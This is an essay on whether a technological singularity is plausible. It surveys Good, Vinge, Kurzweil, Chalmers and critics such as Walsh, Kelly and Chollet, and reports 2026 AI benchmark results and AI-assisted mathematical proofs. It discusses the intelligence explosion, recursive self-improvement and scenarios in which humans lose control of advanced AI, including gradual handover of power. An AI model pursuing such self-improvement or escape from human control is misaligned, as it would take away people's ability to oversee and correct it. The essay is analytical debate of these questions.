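# Is the Technological Singularity a Real Prospect or a Myth? The Arguments, and the Biases Said to Hide AI Risk

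## What is the singularity supposed to be, and what exactly is disputed?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which people can no longer predict or control technological progress. In the best-known version, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it designs a better one, and the process repeats until they lose control of it. Some computer scientists and heads of AI companies expect this within years or decades, and a few say it has begun. Others call it a myth, science fiction or a religion expressed in technical language. The dispute goes back to the 1960s, and it persists partly because "singularity" covers several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

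Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Definitions vary. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes it as AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, which may be a lower bar. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. If each round of that process makes the next one faster, the result is an intelligence explosion. AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including the loss of human control. It excludes lost jobs, faulty hiring software and other harms that a society can survive and correct. A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to misjudge in one direction, as when people planning a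 project nearly always allow too little time.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The core argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

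By definition, the machine is better at design than people are, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone can build it. On that question, Good relied on guesses about cost. Good (1962) supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then produce the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. In his 1965 paper, Good similarly guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, twice the money would probably make it ultraintelligent. The film-maker James Barrat quotes this guess in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Much of the later dispute is about whether going from human-level to ultraintelligent machines would really cost so little.

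Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for three decades, so he gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the range has not yet passed. He described four possible routes (computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and improved human biology) and based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

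Vinge also described what would happen if he were wrong. A minority at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which would put the computers of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. People would enjoy a golden age, but progress would end.

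Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, based his version on the history of technology as a whole. His best-known statement of it is *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but he had already argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that people use the tools of one stage to make the tools of the next, so each stage arrives faster. In his account, any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then switch to another and overall progress continues. He counted five such methods in computing, starting with the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census.

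Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 20,460 years (ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times), while continuous growth gives about 15,000. The doubling rate is more uncertain than the arithmetic, because "progress" has no agreed unit and the ten-year figure is Kurzweil's own reading of history. He dates the singularity to 2045 and expects people to merge with their machines.

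### Three ideas under one name

Vinge, Good and Kurzweil describe different things. Kurzweil's main subject is accelerating change. He concedes that his curve has no mathematical rupture and that growth rates stay finite; the break is only in how things will look to unenhanced humans. An exponential curve has no special point, because growth of a fixed percentage a year looks the same everywhere on it, apart from the scale. A date such as 2045 therefore has to come from something outside the curve, in Kurzweil's case a comparison between computing power and human brains.

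A different and older idea is that the singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about progress approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Vinge himself wrote of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own. This is a claim about what people can know, and Kurzweil rejects its strong form. He thinks humans are capable of enough abstraction to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

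The intelligence explosion is a proposed mechanism that can, on paper, produce a singularity in the literal, mathematical sense. Suppose that the engineers who design computers are themselves programs, and that doubling the speed of computers takes them two years of work at today's speed. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) never exceeds four years. Mathematically, speed becomes infinite at the four-year mark. In practice, limits on manufacturing, power or physics stop the series somewhere, and the open question is how far it gets first. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, and distinguishes it from an explosion in which each generation of designers is more intelligent and not just faster, though each kind of explosion can accelerate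 the other.

Evidence for one of these ideas may have no bearing on another. Fifty more years of cheaper chips would support Kurzweil's acceleration but would not show that a machine can take over research. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, Kurzweil's curve would need a new method of computing to continue, but Good's reasoning would survive because it depends on skill at design, not on a historical trend. Failed forecasts show that a horizon exists, but they don't show that a superhuman mind is behind it, since forecasters also fail to predict wars and stock markets. Some outcomes of an intelligence explosion could still be predictable, just as a spectator can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing which moves will do it.

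In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the world was now in the singularity, and described it as part of one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His claim is about acceleration, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and foresaw only a glut of technical riches without it.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

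In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that a critic has to say which step is wrong. He writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is superintelligence. The argument then runs:

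1. People will create AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create further intelligent systems, such as a war, a natural disaster, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban. "Before long" can mean centuries and "soon after" can mean decades, so a person can accept every line and still think Kurzweil's date is absurd.

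Chalmers supports the premise that there will be AI by pointing out that blind evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that the brain is a physical system engineers could in principle imitate. Philosophers who tie minds to biology dispute this premise. Fisher and Severini name John Searle and Colin McGinn, on whose view some feature of living things may make non-biological intelligence impossible. This objection is limited because the argument only requires a machine that can do a designer's work, so a missing inner life would matter only if it left the machine unable to do that work. The suspicion about neurons that Vinge reported also bears on this premise. So does the complaint that today's language models are the wrong kind of system, but because the argument allows centuries for AI to arrive, that complaint is mostly about timing.

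The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers requires an "extendible" method, meaning one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Ordinary human reproduction creates intelligence but is not extendible. The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that current methods are extendible either. In a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, he argues that a model which learns from what humans do will not do better than humans. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves did surpass every human player, so this limit does not always hold. But games have exact scores, unlike management or design, so these programs do not settle Acemoglu's doubt about much of the work that matters. Some critics go further and deny that minds lie on a single scale on which one could be far above ours.

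To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if every generation of machines designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the twenty-fifth successor is more than ten times as capable as the original. If the gains instead halve each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, even though each machine still designs a better one. Objections based on diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits all concern this step, and can be raised without doubting human-level AI.

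Vinge thought that no law could serve as the defeater Chalmers's rider allows for, because each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures somebody else gets there first. Fisher and Severini propose adding this "competition explosion" to Chalmers's two mechanisms. They also conclude, as Vinge did not, that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. People who campaign for a ban on superintelligence can accept all of Chalmers's premises, since the ban is meant to be a defeater.

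### Possible, near and dangerous

Chalmers's conclusion doesn't address whether superintelligence is close or whether it would do harm. Those are further questions, and writers on the subject have often been careful to separate them. Muehlhauser (2012) defends separate claims about the chance of human-level AI before 2100, an explosion following it, and the stakes. The last claim is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, divides the subject further. He asks whether a superintelligent machine is possible, whether people would build one, and whether the "takeoff" would be hard or soft (roughly, sudden or gradual). He then asks whether one such machine would come to dominate, and whether it would be benevolent.

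People hold most of the possible combinations of these views. Vinge thought the singularity was possible, near and dangerous; he listed human extinction among the outcomes and suspected there might be worse ones. Kurzweil thinks it is possible and near, and expects it to go well, with superhuman intelligences that look to biological humans like "transcendent servants". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), treats the explosion as a grave danger but declines to call it certain, and expects human-level machines around the middle of the century. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, stresses the many obstacles between present systems and AGI, which cast more doubt on whether the singularity is near than on whether it is possible. Fisher and Severini present Searle's view as implying that an explosion of machine intelligence cannot happen. Some people expect no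 explosion but still fear a catastrophe, because humans could hand over markets, armies and governments to merely competent AI one decision at a time.

Good held two of these positions in turn, changing his mind about the danger of an intelligence explosion but not about its likelihood. In 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that an explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. By 1965 he was hopeful. He opened his paper that year by writing that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In 1998, in a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

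Refuting one of these positions therefore leaves others intact. Showing that 2045 is far too early would rebut Kurzweil's date, but it would not address the concern that humans could lose control slowly.

### Two camps, neither of them uniform

Fisher and Severini sort the participants into "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. They then divide each camp by how certain its members claim to be.

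Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, treat the change as inevitable. The group also includes two executives. Altman has the slogan "Moore's Law for everything", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI tries to keep his distance from the singularity movement but shares its confidence in exponential growth. Weak transformationalists, of whom Bostrom is the main example, speak of probabilities. Fisher and Severini doubt that Bostrom got as far from the older writers as he wished. He rejected their trend lines and took his dates from surveys of experts, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, so his dates may still rest on the older writers' assumptions, in more respectable form.

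The sceptics have less in common with one another. The weak sceptics, as Fisher and Severini call them, accept long-range forecasting but dispute the shape of the curve. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that anything under competitive pressure meets a natural limit and follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how long the levelling-off will take. Forecasts based on S-curves can also be wrong. Using adoption figures from the early 2000s, Modis expected internet use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Strong sceptics such as Boden and Acemoglu distrust the long-range forecasting that Modis and Kurzweil both use. Acemoglu limited his own estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

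Fisher and Severini say three questions divide the camps: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up. They think none of these can be settled by scientific proof, and that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon has the heavy burden of showing that the long-run pattern of history holds and that exponential growth continues. That burden fits Kurzweil's argument but fits Chalmers's poorly, because his chain can start with one human-level machine, built by any route at any pace. Evidence can still inform the question about bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini discuss it using economists' measurements of how much a given research effort yields, and better measurements could shift a reasonable person's view.

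People in the debate also use psychology to explain one another's beliefs. Kurzweil says people underrate what is coming because they extrapolate the pace of change they have just lived through, an error he calls the "intuitive linear" view. Critics have long accused him of religious argument. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses the pessimists as naive ideologues or as executives who want regulation to shut out their competitors. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, left Google in 2023 with fears about AI's future. He has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

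## Is a mind far beyond the human one a coherent idea?

Chalmers's argument ends with a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Some critics think this description is meaningless, because intelligence is not something a machine could have vastly more of. Others accept that machines may outdo people but doubt that they could do so by improving themselves. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) concluded that some notions of a singularity are implausible or incoherent, and that the debate had barely begun.

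### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's replies

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) predicts superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that such a machine will redesign itself and that its intelligence will then grow exponentially. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had raised nearly all of the same objections in 2015. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he nevertheless answers Walsh point by point and leans towards thinking that a singularity will happen.

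Walsh begins with the problem of measuring intelligence. If a machine's intelligence goes 1, 2, 4, 8, it is growing exponentially, but if we count the doublings instead, it goes 0, 1, 2, 3, which is a straight line. If he is right, saying that intelligence grows exponentially means nothing until someone picks a scale. Claims about concrete abilities aren't affected, because a machine that designs in a day what takes a team of engineers a year does so whatever scale we use for intelligence. Walsh sets the problem aside and assumes that some reasonable scale exists.

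His "fast thinking dog" argument comes from Vinge's remark that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. If the argument is sound, faster chips alone do not turn a lesser mind into a greater one, and nobody can predict the date of superintelligence from processor speeds alone. But in the speed explosion Chalmers describes, the designers are already competent engineers, and faster hardware only gives them more time.

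Yampolskiy suggests that the dog might learn to play a decent game with thousands of years of training, since its neural network closely resembles a human one. He admits that this is speculation until somebody can simulate a dog. A better reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known proponents, who was answering a different critic. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he imagines running the brains of AI researchers a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new laboratory experiments. Waiting for computations would hold them back, so he guesses that progress might speed up 50 times instead of 1,000. The figure of 50 isn't based on any measurement, but to defend the dog argument, a critic would have to show that progress would barely speed up.

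Walsh next attacks the assumption that human-level intelligence is a tipping point. He argues that human minds are one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and that science since Copernicus has given people little reason to think themselves special. He also asks whether "human-level" means the level of the average person or of the cleverest who ever lived. Proponents answer that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. Walsh considers this circular, because it assumes that people are clever enough to build the machine that starts the process. If he is right, reaching human-level AI would not by itself set off an intelligence explosion. Walsh allows that there may be a tipping point somewhere, but it could lie well above the human level.

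Yampolskiy's answer relies on the Church–Turing thesis, a principle of computer science on which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a computer can. On this view, human intelligence is special because it is universal. But an old desktop computer with enough memory is universal in the same sense, and it hasn't set off runaway progress in AI. The human level matters instead because people do the AI research until a machine can. Once a machine can replace a competent researcher, progress no longer depends on how many people a company can hire. The threshold is therefore the level of a working researcher. This answers Walsh's question about which human to measure against, but it doesn't show that crossing the threshold would have large effects.

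Walsh considers his "meta-intelligence" argument one of his strongest. He argues that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. By 2016, deep learning, the method behind current AI, had made computers far better at recognising speech, but recognising speech had done nothing to improve deep learning. Human researchers had made those improvements, with difficulty. People can likewise learn French or chess, but hardly anyone learns how to learn better in general, and the slow rise in raw IQ scores over the last century suggests that doing so has become no easier. If the argument is sound, rising scores on tasks are no evidence that self-improvement is approaching, and Chalmers's step from AI to a machine more intelligent than any human fails.

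Yampolskiy also thinks this is probably the strongest objection. He replies that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in every domain, including AI research. That works for a machine that is already superintelligent, but the dispute is about how a human-level machine would become superintelligent. The better answer is that AI research is itself a task, made up of reading papers, writing code, running experiments and deciding which to run next. A speech recogniser does none of this, but a system that writes and tests training code does some of it. An intelligence explosion would need machines that are better than people at AI research, regardless of their ability in other fields. Walsh's distinction then becomes an empirical question about whether AI systems can do the work of AI researchers.

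His argument from diminishing returns is more about the pace of improvement than the idea of superintelligence. Two other arguments do bear on that idea, because they concern upper limits.

One argument is that physical limits put a ceiling on intelligence. Nothing can travel faster than light, and no observer can know both a particle's position and its momentum exactly at once. Complex systems may have limits of their own. Walsh gives the example of Dunbar's number, the estimate that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. If the argument is sound, intelligence must stop growing somewhere. Walsh concedes that he has no reason to place that point near the human level, though he sees little reason to place it far above. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too distant to matter. Yudkowsky compares limited intelligence to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but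 is still hot enough to kill anyone nearby.

Board games show that how far a machine can surpass people depends on the task. Programmers have solved draughts, so nobody will improve on the best programs. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years when AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned it in three days without seeing a human game and far surpassed the best players, which showed that their play had been far from the best possible. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there is in science and engineering, but human brains must run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and a data centre has neither restriction.

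The other limit comes from the theory of computation. Some problems are undecidable, so no procedure can solve every case, and for others the work grows so fast that better hardware hardly helps. If a computer can just manage to compare every round trip through 20 cities, one a thousand times faster can manage only 22. If Walsh's argument is sound, no mind will solve everything, and a superintelligence would fail at some of the problems that people cannot solve. Yampolskiy answers that nobody requires a superintelligence to solve unsolvable problems. Walsh himself notes that these results often concern the worst case, and that much of AI consists of shortcuts that work well in practice. Mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities by using better algorithms, and a more intelligent designer could also find better algorithms.

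### One scale or many

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to the concept more directly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argues that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone, but neither is above or below a person. He pictures a space of possible minds, each with its own mixture of abilities. If he is right without qualification, minds cannot be ranked from the mouse to the human and on to something higher.

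Minds can still be compared even if intelligence has many dimensions. A decathlete who beats a rival in all ten events is better however the events are weighted. The weighting matters only when each of them wins some events. Similarly, a machine that outdid every person at every intellectual task would be more intelligent on any weighting, so the idea is coherent. Kelly can still doubt that anyone will build such a machine, on the grounds that engineers have to trade one ability against another, but that is a claim about engineering and cost that evidence could count against.

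A quality can also be useful to talk about even if it has several measures. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, compares intelligence to physical strength. Strength has many measures, but they correlate, so it makes sense to call one person stronger than another. The comparison is weaker for machines, since abilities that go together in people may not go together in software. AI systems in 2026 are uneven in this way, which supports Kelly's view.

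But if a machine can be strong in some abilities and weak in others, it could surpass people at AI research while remaining worse than them at much else, which is all an intelligence explosion requires to begin. Kelly's point helps the sceptic only if AI research draws on so many different abilities, including the judgement to tell a promising idea from a dull one, that the machine's weakest ability limits its research.

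### Chollet's brain in a jar

François Chollet, the French engineer who created the programming library Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. He wrote that proponents of an intelligence explosion imagine a "brain in jar" that engineers can keep making more intelligent whatever its situation. Chollet argues, in points reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that intelligence is "situational", that most human intelligence sits in civilisation and its tools, and that the environment currently limits people more than the brain does.

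He supports the claim that there is no general intelligence with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that this average includes mostly worlds without any pattern, unlike the one we live in. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads. After four heads and no tails that is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about two thirds. The rule's estimate approaches the true bias of any coin as the tosses accumulate, though a forecaster who knew the bias in advance would do slightly better at first.

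A forecaster who treats every possible sequence as equally likely never learns anything, and still gives even odds after a thousand heads in a row. A person is more general than Laplace's rule. If the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts each toss. So some methods are more general than others in any world that has regularities, and the theorem doesn't show that people are the most general. Yudkowsky's reply seems decisive against this use of the theorem.

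Chollet's examples from biology are harder to dismiss. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and he reports that children who grow up without human company never acquire language or ordinary human thought. Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but says this leaves open how much. An AI might need three days or three decades to master an octopus's body. Nearly every child in our evolutionary past had human company, so there was no pressure for brains to evolve that could do without it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start out with much of what Chollet says civilisation contains. Their dependence on that writing fits his view, but it hasn't stopped them from being useful.

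He also argues that if brainpower were the deciding factor, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power, which they don't. Yudkowsky answers that humans differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds, and that the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that people could never reach the Moon.

In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), an outlet sympathetic to the sceptics, Chollet notes that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He infers that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that no single AI will then be able to design an intelligence greater than its own either. Yudkowsky points to Garry Kasparov, who in 1999 won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, led by four masters. A mind that is only somewhat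 better can beat a great many that coordinate badly. An AI company can also run thousands of copies of one system, so a single human brain is the wrong comparison.

Chollet's remaining argument is about bottlenecks. In an interview transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but expects each improvement to turn some other part of the system into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky's points about coins and chess don't address this. Yudkowsky's favourite example, Go, also has an exact score, which most of science lacks.

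### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

These objections often come with the claim that machines only repeat what they have seen, and cannot reason or discover. Chollet made his version testable. He defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new tasks, and in 2019 he published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises an August 2024 talk in which he said that language models could not scale to AGI, and that their apparent progress on weak points came from superficial, brittle fixes.

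By July 2026 AI systems had nearly solved ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The foundation had released a much harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts players in small game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out both the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. According to the paper released with the test, the best AI system scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9% on another with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models.

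These scores refute the strong claim that systems built on language models cannot solve unfamiliar problems. They are weaker evidence of how far the ability extends, because the environments are small and respond at once to every move, and companies can train their systems on similar puzzles. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven major open problems in mathematics, none of which was designed as a test for machines. The mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. A month later the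 company released 706 significant results at once, by the count in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a known and trivial set, lie on one line. The zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from the standard estimate. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, rather than an ordinary paper.

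Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why a computer check of such a proof is more reliable than having one AI check another's work. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the axioms of logic. It follows fixed rules and doesn't guess as a language model does, and programmers have written independent versions in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the rest. The day after the announcement, both the non-profit that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

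A checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Two comparison tools therefore tested whether the theorems in the code match the accepted definitions. All five main theorems do, according to a log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT and cited in *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. On 22 November a repeat check of the full proof with Lean's own kernel was still running. The library also covers a generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, but not the wider classes that some mathematicians have in mind. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

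James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, says in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody yet understands the whole proof. The article also reports that the Clay institute has not decided whether to award its prize. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The other results have had less scrutiny. Nobody has verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution with the same confidence, according to a BBC report relayed in UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted that nobody outside their team had checked it. OpenAI has warned that the October results it has not put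 into a language like Lean could contain errors.

### Who found the proof

The checks establish that the proof is correct, but not who thought of it. The only witness to that is Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude and made his announcement in the week of the company's stock-market flotation. In his note, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge divides the credit fairly precisely. By his account, he planned to combine two quite different ideas that he knew from a simplified setting, and he guided the search to the right analogous setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude in particular with proposing to link together a chain of operations called theta lifts, with the chain's length equal to the square root of the range of numbers under study. He says there were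 tens of comparable moments.

He also admits to a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, thinks it is outrageous to release a proof one does not fully understand. Steven Strogatz of Cornell sees "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces the press report that contains both comments.

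An earlier attempt suggests that the person guiding Claude mattered. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and Claude failed, though it produced a lesser result about the function's zeros. Alpöge used an unreleased version, so a stronger model may also explain the difference. Nobody has published a comparison that would separate the two explanations.

The proof does not show that the problem was beyond human reach either. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has spent almost twelve years on a different proof without AI. He says his draft of more than 900 pages is not fit for submission, but Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, calls it credible and without major gaps. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. So far, they have demonstrated much greater speed and some ideas that an expert says he would not have had.

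### What the results refute

Connes's claim has failed for at least one of the seven problems. The general claim that machines can only repeat known arguments has also failed, if Alpöge's account of the theta lifts is even roughly accurate. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result related to the hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, he says that the November proof looks "completely different", but this is a first impression, since nobody has read that proof in full. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, denies that the proof is mathematics at all and compares it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter. That is a serious complaint for someone who values mathematics as a human activity,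 but it matters less to the singularity argument, which depends only on whether a machine can reach the result.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, still thinks language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as he told the French outlet Alliancy in September 2026. He thinks a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and then plan with what it has learned. Proofs about prime numbers are not evidence for or against that claim.

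They do bear on another argument he has made in talks since 2023. A language model writes one small piece at a time, and if each piece has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that all n pieces are right is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of writing 17 million correct lines would be about one in 24 million. The proof exists because Lean rejects faulty steps and the writer can try again, so errors need not accumulate. LeCun's argument is stronger where nothing catches the mistakes, as in much of business, politics and long-range planning.

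The proof does not affect the arguments from physical and computational limits, because those limits never ruled out proving a provable theorem. It somewhat strengthens Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions, since, as Understanding AI puts it, models might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Chollet can point out that the proof relies on Mathlib, a library that people built over years, and that a human specialist had to point the machine in the right direction.

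Walsh's meta-intelligence argument also stands for now, because proving the Riemann hypothesis did not make Claude any better at proving things. Yudkowsky expects that to change. In the reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. Parts of that work are clearly testable. For example, an engineer can time a piece of training code before and after a change and know within hours whether it runs faster. It is much harder to test whether a new training idea will still help in a model a hundred times larger, because finding out may require building that model.

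## Would diminishing returns stop AI from improving itself ever faster?

If AI systems learn to do all of AI research, including the parts that are hard to test, will an intelligence explosion follow? Good took it for granted that it would. Sceptics' main quantitative argument is that each improvement will be harder to find than the last, and that the extra difficulty could cancel out the extra ability. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), agrees that they are asking the right question. He thinks the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking power a machine gains by using its existing thinking power to improve itself.

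### Curves that flatten

Modis claims that technologies follow S-curves. On the standard S-curve, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls steadily as the quantity rises toward its ceiling. A technology at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its original rate, and at half its ceiling it grows at half the original rate. Early growth is almost impossible to tell from exponential growth, so data from those years can't show where the ceiling is.

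Modis uses world population as an example, according to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student essay on a Stanford website, and so does the philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. There are now a little over eight billion people, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a fair warning against assuming that a trend will continue, but it also shows how much a quantity can grow before it levels off.

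Computer chips matter more to Kurzweil's forecast. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect the doubling to end this decade, and that most of the others think it already has. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed chips overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. An AI that improves software could still run on existing chips.

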